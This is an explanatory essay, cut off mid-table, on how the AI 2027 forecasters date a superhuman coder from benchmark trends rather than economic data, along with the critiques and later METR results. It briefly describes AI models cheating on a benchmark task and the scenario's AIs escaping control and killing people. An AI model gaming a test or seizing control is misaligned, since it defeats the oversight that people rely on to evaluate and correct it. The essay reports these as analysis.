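# How the AI 2027 authors ground their forecasts in benchmarks rather than economic data

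## What AI 2027 forecasts and why its authors look at capability before the economy

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might overtake people at every kind of intellectual work by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group in Berkeley, California, published it on April 3, 2025. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to do AI research. The systems take over the company's programming, then the rest of its research, and each generation speeds up work on the next. In the autumn of 2027 the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain continues at full speed and loses control of its AIs, which kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down and people stay in charge.

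The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he wrote an earlier, quicker scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. It included chip export controls and $100 million training runs, and came out more than a year before ChatGPT. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. His coauthors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative; Thomas Larsen, who used to run an AI policy group; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who forecast computing power and security; and Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

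The case for the date is in a separate supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). Lifland wrote it with Nikola Jurkovic and three professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, and is the only person who worked on both documents. *Timelines Forecast* contains two models, each based on a measure of what AI systems can do. One measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. The other is RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which METR, an organization that tests AI systems, scores AIs and human experts on the same continuous scale.

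Neither model has a term for AI companies' revenue or for economic growth. The closest they come to economic data is the historical fall in the price of running AI, which the forecasters use to guess how soon a capable system will become cheap to run. Each forecaster considers the wider economy only at the end, when they adjust the models' output by judgment for omitted factors, including macroeconomic conditions. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario does include economic figures. For example, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026, and the stock market rises 30% that year. But the authors expect these as consequences of AI progress, and the forecast date does not depend on them.

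### The superhuman coder and its dates

Lifland and Jurkovic try to forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive. A company has one when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent, on average, completing AI research coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed here means how quickly an agent finishes tasks, regardless of how fast it writes or thinks. The tasks can be in any researcher's specialty and include implementing experiments, but not deciding which ones to run.

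Take a company with 500 research engineers. It would have to run 15,000 agents on a twentieth of its computing power, each finishing in one hour what the best engineer finishes in thirty. An AI that matched that engineer at the same speed and cost would fall well short. (The AI Futures Project has since moved to a somewhat weaker target, the automated coder: AI for which the leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.)

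In the scenario, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, Agent-3, in March 2027. The company runs 200,000 copies, which the authors equate to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. OpenBrain's algorithms still improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because of bottlenecks elsewhere and diminishing returns to coding labor. AI that is superhuman at all of AI research arrives in August, and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December.

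None of the supplement's forecasters had 2027 as a final median, the date by which they gave the superhuman coder an even chance of existing. These were their figures at publication:

| Forecaster | Median from the time horizon model | Median from the RE-Bench model | Final median, all things considered | 80% interval around the final median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
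| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| FutureSearch (three forecasters) | none | 2032 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

All of the figures assume no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious supply chain disruption. Lifland's final median is later than either model's output. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland attributes this to the chance that the models had a poor framework or missed something, and to other rules of thumb that mostly suggested later dates.

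The most likely year for an event can come before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 16% to 2027, 14% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over the following decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. Forecasts of a new technology often have this lopsided shape, because the technology can't arrive in the past but could arrive almost arbitrarily late. The supplement's authors all had 2027 as one of the most likely years, and the scenario's date was a best guess in that sense.

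The difference between the authors' most likely year and their medians was easy to miss. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo writes the milestones on a whiteboard and puts the superhuman coder in early 2027 "if current trends hold", but gives no median. Several newspapers later compared the scenario's 2027 date with the authors' newer medians and reported a larger shift toward later dates than had occurred. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's introduction saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians had been somewhat later.

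The March 2027 date also predates the models, so it was not calculated from them. In AXRP's August 2026 podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that the first draft dates from early 2024, about a year before METR published its time horizons. When they began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had hardly begun to train for those. He also knew of no benchmark on which AI would still have room to improve after 2027 if the trend continued. Moving the story by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting, and Lifland described the timelines supplement as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

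The benchmark work moved Lifland's and Kokotajlo's timelines in opposite directions. Lifland's median for AGI was 2035 in mid-2024. It fell to 2032 that December, after early versions of the model gave shorter timelines than Lifland expected and AI systems scored better than expected on RE-Bench, and it was 2031 on publication. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. He credited the argument from RE-Bench that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing, but said a slowdown in the gains from pretraining had probably made him receptive to it.

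### A milestone inside one company

Lifland told AXRP that the team started with coding because it most wanted to know when AI would automate AI research, and it expects coding to be the first part of that research to be automated. Capabilities might improve very quickly once AI research is automated. This target largely determines which evidence is relevant. Lifland and Jurkovic ask when the leading company will develop a superhuman coder for internal use, which can happen before customers pay for it or the rest of the economy uses it.

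In the scenario, the economic effect comes after the capability. OpenBrain holds back Agent-2 in January 2027 and keeps Agent-3 in-house in March. By June its AI research is running at ten times its unaided speed, but it sells no version of Agent-3 until July, when it releases the cheaper Agent-3-mini. Agent-3 brings in no revenue from customers between March and July, so no one could tell from sales figures that the milestone had passed.

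Secrecy is only part of the explanation. OpenBrain sells weaker systems throughout 2025 and 2026, and revenue from those might show how fast the company was progressing. Secrecy also limits the benchmark data, since the time horizon estimate that Lifland and Jurkovic start from describes public models. They correct for this with a median allowance of 1.2 months.

The stronger reason is that a time horizon is closer to the work an engineer does. It is measured in hours of coding, so people can at least argue about how many hours' worth of work an AI must handle before it can replace an engineer. It is much harder to say what a company's annual revenue would be on the day that happens. Lifland has described looking for a trend where people roughly agree both on how to extend it and on which level amounts to the milestone. Lifland thinks METR's trend does this better than any earlier one, but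 says in the same interview that people still disagree wildly about the level.

### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Kokotajlo had distrusted economic indicators since well before either benchmark existed. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he objected to the common habit of defining powerful AI by its effect on growth. Ajeya Cotra, for example, thought of transformative AI as software that would multiply the world economy's growth rate by ten. Paul Christiano proposed defining a slow transition as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Kokotajlo had also heard people say that transformative AI must be more than five years away because otherwise it would already be visibly adding to growth.

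He wanted instead to predict the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It might come when a company deploys a dangerous system, when it finishes training one, or years earlier through the influence of weaker systems. It would probably be a drawn-out period rather than a single day.

Kokotajlo argues that faster growth would be an effect of AI progress, because nothing else he can think of seems likely to speed up the world economy within about twenty years. He considers space mining, fusion power and 3D printing. So growth will pick up some time after AI gains the abilities that drive it. He compares forecasting AI by extending the GDP curve to predicting fossil fuel consumption by extending the trend in global temperature. Temperature does reflect fuel consumption, but only after a delay, and other factors affect it too.

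Like faster economic growth, the point of no return would be an effect of AI progress. It would follow from some set of abilities after a delay, but those abilities may differ from the ones that speed up the economy, and the two delays may differ in length. Anyone who expects the two events to come together therefore has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar. Until someone does, growth is a noisy guide to the point of no return. The noise is a bigger problem than the delay, because if growth always trailed capability by five years, a forecaster could correct for that by subtracting five years.

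Kokotajlo then gives reasons why the economy might well be the slower of the two. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Automating a large share of jobs takes AI that is cheaper than people, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day could be the power behind a political faction. Accelerating the world economy may require new products, new factories and a fight with established firms. Political and military change can go faster, and he points out that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. In another case, rival superpowers hoard their best AI research and keep it off the market, which prevents growth that could have happened. Research tools might also improve one another so quickly that dangerous systems exist before the useful ones have had time to spread. The last two cases resemble the plot of *AI 2027*.

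Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and other peoples could do little to reverse it. World output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. People usually date the Industrial Revolution from 1760, and growth took off around 1850, so conquest on that scale came before the economic acceleration. Kokotajlo is right to warn against relying on the comparison. It is a single case that he picked to fit, and he admits that it is unclear what in it would correspond to a failure to align AI with human aims.

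He also concedes that the point of no return could come just as growth accelerates, or years afterwards, and he calls his own arguments inconclusive. He considers the objection that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to be catastrophic, so some extra growth should show up first. He replies that AI might have to automate something like 30% of human tasks before world growth visibly changed, and that by then it might also be capable of at least one kind of takeover. The 30% figure is an illustration and is not based on data.

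The essay defends the method in *AI 2027* less fully than it seems to. It is about world GDP, which was so large that AI companies barely registered in it at the time, and those companies' revenue is a much more direct signal. Replying to another objection, Kokotajlo says that the market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better proxy than world output, and that he would like to see someone explore the idea. The essay's argument also doesn't imply that benchmarks predict well. A benchmark score, like GDP, is an effect of underlying ability, so people who rely on benchmarks need to show that scores move together with the ability to do an engineer's job. Kokotajlo demands the same kind of evidence from people who rely on GDP.

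### The case for economic evidence

Three weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Ege Erdil chose economic data over benchmarks in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He agrees that short timelines rest on extending some trend, but argues that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work, and that people cannot infer which jobs AI can do from how impressive it seems to have become. He thinks revenue trends are probably the most reliable, and Nvidia's the best of them, because the chipmaker publishes quarterly accounts and sells to both AI labs and large technology companies.

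Extending a revenue curve to forecast a date requires a target level of revenue. Erdil starts from US wages. Labor receives about 60% of GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is roughly a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven to eight years.

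Erdil doesn't expect it to. Nvidia's annualized revenue had grown linearly since early 2023, by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries to get there. Erdil thinks that is far too pessimistic and prefers a path between the two, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling. The precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. This gives a median of about 20 years for automating all remote work, with a 30% chance that it takes ten or less.

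Much of the difference between Erdil's forecast and *AI 2027* arises because they date different events. Erdil forecasts when AI could replace every remote worker in the world, while *AI 2027* forecasts when it could replace the programmers at one company. The first is a far larger job, and revenue is a better measure of it. Erdil argues that AI research is as messy as other remote work, so AI should not master it much earlier, and that even if it did, a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit the gains. Erdil grants that these arguments "are not very strong", and puts about 10% on a tenfold acceleration of algorithmic progress, with little growth in computing power, at some point in the following decade. Broad revenue is a sensible guide to both events if Erdil is right. But if AI research can run ahead of the rest of the economy, as Lifland and Kokotajlo argue, Erdil's curve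 dates an event that comes well after the one they care about.

Another of Erdil's observations makes revenue look like a worse measure of capability. AI companies were earning roughly $10,000 a year for each top-grade chip in use, and that figure had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release, although the models had improved dramatically. Revenue had grown because companies were running more chips. Better models presumably helped create the demand for those chips, but a forecaster looking only at revenue per chip would have missed the improvement.

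Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize benchmarks on different grounds. *AI as Normal Technology*, also from April 2025 and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes progress in AI methods from the development of useful applications, and both from people's adoption of those applications. Benchmarks measure progress in methods. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but this is very little evidence of whether it can practice law, because the exam emphasizes recall of subject matter and a lawyer's harder tasks have no single correct answer. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the easier a task is to score, the less it generally resembles professional work. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its users take it to measure.

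Narayanan and Kapoor add that adoption is slow even when the technology is good. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, until factory owners rebuilt their plants around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor want data on how intensively people use AI, and "uplift" studies in which researchers build an application and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. They prefer this evidence to revenue or GDP. The AI Futures Project later added both measured speed-ups and revenue to its model in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

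*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, deals mostly with adoption. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, and that the users who matter most in the AI 2027 scenario are the AI labs, followed by governments and the military. Labs face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and can use a new model as soon as they have it. The forty years it took to rebuild factories are a poor guide to how fast a software company will adopt its own software. The reply also cites the rapid growth in people's spending on AI as a sign of how much it matters to them, so the team had no objection in principle to economic data as evidence of use.

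This answers the point about slow adoption but not the one about construct validity. A lab can put a new model to work the day it finishes training and still find that, despite excellent RE-Bench scores, it cannot do the engineers' jobs. The two camps are closer on this point than their titles suggest. In November 2025 they published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They all think it possible that AI will match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, including RE-Bench, by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this would not make the underlying work easy to automate. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that there is an important gap between scores and real-world usefulness, but they think it is smaller. They count RE-Bench and HCAST, the task collection behind METR's time horizons, as important evidence of how near the automation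 of AI research is. The two camps still disagree about the size of the gap, which Lifland and Jurkovic had tried to estimate in months.

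## Extending the trend in task length to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler model sets a demanding target to allow for the gap between test scores and real work. The forecaster starts with the length of task that AI could complete in early 2025, extends METR's trend to the length at which an AI could do all of a leading company's coding, and then adjusts the date for cost, speed and unreleased models. The resulting date depends mostly on the target length and the shape of the trend.

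### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each. For each AI, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

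p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic use the 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

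A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, which AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do. It also averages over uneven abilities. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

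Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are self-contained and METR can score them automatically, whereas most real work is messier. The people METR times know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An engineer who already knew the code would need less time.

In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, and about every 3.5 months from 2024 onward. The faster figure came from only a few models. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9. Their estimate fit the following months well. In August, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the year's doubling time at around 135 days, or 4.4 months.

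### From 15 minutes to ten years

The model starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs is 10 years, and Jurkovic's is 1.5 months. Both are in working time, at 2,000 hours a year. Lifland thinks the AI would have to handle real work that takes the best engineers, with strong incentives, about six months. The 10-year figure is the equivalent for METR's tidier tasks and its way of timing people. Lifland's estimate is very uncertain, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

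Ten years of work is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times 15 minutes. Going from 15-minute tasks to ten-year tasks takes about 16.3 doublings, because 2 to the power 16.3 is roughly 80,000. At 4.5 months per doubling, that takes 73 months.

This is the exponential case. In the superexponential case each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. If T is the first doubling time and d is the ratio between one doubling time and the next, here 0.9, then n doublings take

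T + Td + Td² + … + Tdⁿ⁻¹ = T(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

With 16.3 doublings this comes to about 37 months, half the exponential figure. The same arithmetic for both forecasters gives:

| Forecaster | Target in working hours | Doublings needed | Months, exponential | Months, superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 20,000 | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| Jurkovic | 250 | 10 | 45 | 29 |

Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but on the superexponential curve it takes only eight months more to reach.

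The forecasters then add a median of 4 months for the speed and low cost that a superhuman coder also needs. They would have added 6.9 months if AIs had started at human-level cost and speed, but AIs were already several times cheaper and faster than people on METR's tasks. Finally, they subtract 1.2 months to account for unreleased models.

The largest adjustment is for AI's own help with research. The 73 and 37 months are months of progress at the 2024 rate, and the forecasters expect that rate to rise. They assume that half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI speeds up only the first half. Lifland's AI R&D progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up research on algorithms, rises from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. With the published code and Lifland's median inputs, the exponential case's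 77 months of progress (73 plus 4) take about 40 calendar months from April 2025, ending in mid-2028. The superexponential case's 41 months take about 21, ending around the end of 2026. Lifland's median of August 2027, which comes from many simulations with randomly drawn inputs, lies between these dates.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The computational physicist titotal worked through this code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025) and objected above all to the superexponential curve. As n grows, dⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the sum above approaches T/(1 − d). With a first doubling of 4.5 months and d at 0.9, the limit is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. Past that point, the formula returns complex numbers.

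The limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the target. An AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would pass a target of a trillion years by 2029. titotal cites a Reddit user who set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds and reran the full simulation. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland had given this curve a 45% weight and Jurkovic 40%. Neither had put any uncertainty on the 10% figure, although the limit depends heavily on it, falling from 56 months at 8% to 22 months at 20%.

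The AI 2027 authors answered the nanosecond example in December 2025. They wrote that if doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, a much less capable AI should start with a much longer doubling time. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore move the whole curve to the right. This is a fair answer to the example, but it gives no reason to think that doublings get easier.

The authors gave two arguments that the length of tasks AI can do will grow faster than exponentially. The first is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, since the scale consists of tasks that people can do. If a finite amount of computing power is enough to build such an AI, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. The supplement had mentioned this argument in April without endorsing it, and titotal rejected it, partly because a person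 with unlimited time could accomplish almost anything. The second argument is that projects of every length depend on the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a one-month task may need to learn little more to do a two-month one. titotal suspected the opposite for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

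By December the authors thought they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% probability. Their arguments support faster growth eventually, but the forecast depends on when it begins. Lifland's intuition was that the effect becomes substantial for tasks of weeks to months, and that the 10% rule is too aggressive at shorter lengths. This concession is considerable because by the time the horizon reaches one working week, the rule has already cut the doubling time from 4.5 months to about 2.1. Lifland's May 2025 revision had partly dealt with this by starting the acceleration at a later, randomly drawn horizon in most simulations.

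Later statistical work gives little support for an early speed-up in the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Elsewhere, each doubling of task length adds about the same difficulty. However, none of these tasks is months long, and Lifland expects the speed-up to be strong at that length.

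### Backcasts and the interpolation bug

titotal also ran the model backwards, a test known as a backcast. It put the multiplier for 2022 at about 0.6. A multiplier below 1 would mean that AI tools had been slowing research down, whereas Jurkovic's estimate was that the tools of 2022–2024 had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. The median superexponential curve also missed METR's past measurements badly. The exponential curve came closer, but only because the model assumed slower research in the past. titotal pointed out that once AI speeds up research, even the "exponential" case grows faster than exponentially over time.

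The main cause was a bug. Lifland had meant the *extra* speed from AI, which is the multiplier minus 1, to grow by a constant percentage with each step of progress. It should have risen from 0.1 to 7.5, reaching their geometric mean of 0.87 at the halfway point, for a multiplier of 1.87. The code instead applied the percentage growth to the whole multiplier, which rose from 1.1 to 8.5 and reached 3.06 at the halfway point. Research on algorithms at that point therefore ran about 1.6 times as fast as Lifland intended. With the correct formula, the 77 months in the example above take about 50 calendar months instead of 40. In the full simulation, the fix delayed Lifland's median by 9 months.

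After the authors corrected the code, the superexponential curve fitted past horizons much better. They admitted that this was partly luck, since they had not run a backcast before publishing and would have found the bug if they had. The exponential curve now fitted the three earliest measurements worse. The authors give those measurements little weight because METR used a different set of very short tasks for the oldest models.

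### Six curves through the same data

A good backcast would not have settled the matter, since very different curves can fit the same few points. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's eleven measurements, and the fits were almost equally close. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other had reached only a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data to trust, and read off when they met the two forecasters' targets:

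| Assumption behind the curve | Reaches Jurkovic's target | Reaches Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential case, with Jurkovic's median inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The 2024–2025 doubling time continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run doubling time continues | 2031 | 2035 |
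| Progress levels off at an arbitrary 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The authors liked this part of the critique and agreed that people can draw many lines through the data. They disagreed about what follows. titotal wanted a model to have strong conceptual support or a record of fitting data before anyone makes decisions with it, and thought that a model with nine or more parameters had neither. Lifland and Kokotajlo had replied on the day the critique appeared that nobody can yet validate every factor that matters, that it is still important to make a best guess at how each one affects the forecast, and that theirs was the least bad model available. titotal's demand seems too strict for a question on which people have to act anyway. But the table does show how much of the forecast was a choice of curve.

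The authors had also publicized a curve that their model did not produce. A graph on the AI 2027 website showed horizons rising steeply to a superhuman coder in March 2027. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Alexander called the curve AI 2027's prediction, and he and Kokotajlo cited new METR results as modest support for it. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve was only a rough illustration. The authors apologized, and later found that the curve itself had a bug and rose faster in 2025 than nearly all the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027.

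The graph also misled critics. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the AI 2027 line would be at 4 hours by the end of the year, and took this as strong evidence against the superexponential model. But it was much weaker evidence against the model than against the graph, which was only an illustration.

The authors paid $500 each to titotal and another reviewer, Peter Johnson, whose suggestions had a larger effect. Lifland included most of Johnson's suggestions in his May 2025 revision, which moved the model's median from August 2027 to February 2029. Better treatment of diminishing returns to research accounted for 13 months of that change. With the interpolation fix as well, Lifland's median became November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

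Throughout the critique, titotal checked the forecast against METR's measurements and never proposed revenue as a better guide. Economic growth and total investment appear only in a list of factors that the model leaves out. The two sides disagreed about the shape of the curve and how much rigour the authors could justifiably claim for it.

### METR's results since the forecast

AI systems soon became too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. When METR (2026) enlarged the collection in January 2026, it acknowledged that the newest models already failed relatively few of the tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted that month that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the benchmark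 had too few hard tasks left to distinguish between strong models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning to its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On November 20, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post, reported the same pace early in the year but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

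The longer tasks extend METR's range, but their lengths are less certain because METR has only estimated how long they would take people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's whole analysis. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters can therefore rely more on the slope of the trend than on estimates of how far away the target is.

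METR also tested AIs on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AIs designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. A superhuman coder, as defined, doesn't have to decide what to study, so this result counts more against the automation of AI research as a whole than against the forecast of a superhuman coder.

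The new figures allow a rough check on the curves. Suppose the 50% horizon is a working week and the 80% horizon is still a fifth as long, about 8 hours. Under the 10% rule, the doubling time would by now have fallen to 2.7 months, even without AI helping with research. METR's 3.6 months is an average over a longer period, but it fits a fast exponential better. If that pace holds, the 80% horizon will reach Jurkovic's target in spring 2028 and Lifland's in spring 2030, between the third and fourth of titotal's curves. The two fastest curves have already proved wrong, since on both, the horizon passes Jurkovic's 250 hours by mid-2026.

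Forecasts of a plateau have done worse. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, a curve that rises steeply and then levels off, to METR's data for 15 leading models. The fit put the inflection point, after which growth slows, at June 6, 2025. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, and the longest time horizons around that date were between one and a half and two hours, so the fit implied a ceiling of three to four hours. About two weeks after the paper's date, METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the low end of the confidence interval was above that ceiling.

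Ge and colleagues' second model multiplies two sigmoids, one for a language model's basic abilities and one for its trained reasoning. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026 and then flattened. METR's November update shows no such flattening. Ge and colleagues had offered both fits as plausible alternatives. They did not claim to have a rigorous forecast, and they said a new breakthrough could keep growth going. For the simple sigmoid, they had measured errors in the horizons themselves instead of their logarithms, so the few longest horizons largely determined where that curve bent. METR objects to logistic fits for a similar reason, which is that small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously while growth still looks exponential.

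## From a research benchmark to real work at an AI company

In their second model, "benchmarks and gaps", Lifland and Jurkovic try to estimate the gap between test scores and real work piece by piece. They forecast when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, then add the months of progress it will need for each part of an engineer's job that RE-Bench leaves out. Lifland gave this model significantly more weight than the time horizon model, which accounts for all of those missing abilities by setting one very long time horizon as the target.

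### Reaching the top of RE-Bench

RE-Bench tasks resemble everyday engineering at an AI company, such as writing a script to train a model or making existing code run faster. Each task has a scoring function that people and AIs can run while they work. METR's reference solutions score 1, and better solutions score more. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks. They dropped one because an AI could do well on it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. Five tasks is a small sample. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* gave this as a reason not to read much into OpenAI's o3 doing worse on RE-Bench than other models.

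The median human score on RE-Bench was 0.12 after two hours of work and 0.66 after eight. The best AI in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.6 by making many attempts and keeping the best one. Lifland and Jurkovic count the benchmark as saturated when an AI averages 1.5 without costing more than a person. They set this threshold below 1.67, the average of METR's estimates of the highest achievable scores, to be sure it was possible to reach. An AI scoring 1.5 would beat about 95% of the human attempts, but they still expected it to need a lot of supervision on real eight-hour tasks.

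To date saturation, they fitted a logistic curve to the record scores over time:

s(t) = U / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here U is the ceiling, k is the steepness, and m is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling. Nobody knew the ceiling, so the forecasters assumed it was about 2, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Under that assumption, the fit projected saturation in 2026.

The assumed ceiling matters because the curve flattens as the score approaches it. At the same steepness, going from 0.6 to 1.5 takes about 40% longer with a ceiling of 1.67 than with a ceiling of 2. If the ceiling is 1.5 or lower, the score never reaches 1.5. When titotal fitted the ceiling along with the other parameters, the curve levelled off close to the existing record. titotal meant this to show that such data cannot determine a ceiling, not that AI had nearly finished improving. Lifland replied that a curve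 with a maximum of 0.5 deserves no weight when solutions that score 1 already exist. This is a good reason to reject titotal's fit, but not a reason to choose 2 over 1.67.

titotal then found that the fitted curve never enters the simulation. The code contains no RE-Bench data, and each forecaster types in a range of saturation dates. Lifland and FutureSearch used an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic used August 2025 to November 2026. The curve's own interval ran from early 2026 to early 2027. titotal at first accused the supplement of leaving out the typed-in dates, then found them in a table and apologized, but still thought the text implied that the simulation used the curve.

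Lifland answered that the fit had informed the dates, and that forecasters should be free to adjust a fit using their judgment. They had reason to adjust this one because its interval reflected only uncertainty about the ceiling, and because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025.

titotal also argued that the whole step was unnecessary, which was harder to answer. After saturation the model goes back to extending time horizons, as the simpler model does. But it starts from a future date, for which the forecasters have to guess the horizon, the doubling time and the speed of research, although METR had already measured the horizon and its doubling time for the present. Lifland described the step as partly left over from a version older than METR's time horizon paper. In December 2025 the authors wrote that they "basically agree" that it had no point, and they dropped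 RE-Bench from their next model.

### Seven gaps

The rest of the model is a list of seven gaps between saturating RE-Bench and being a superhuman coder. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so an AI has to pass them in order and the forecasters can add up the times. These are the median estimates, in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate:

| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
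|---|---|---|---|---|
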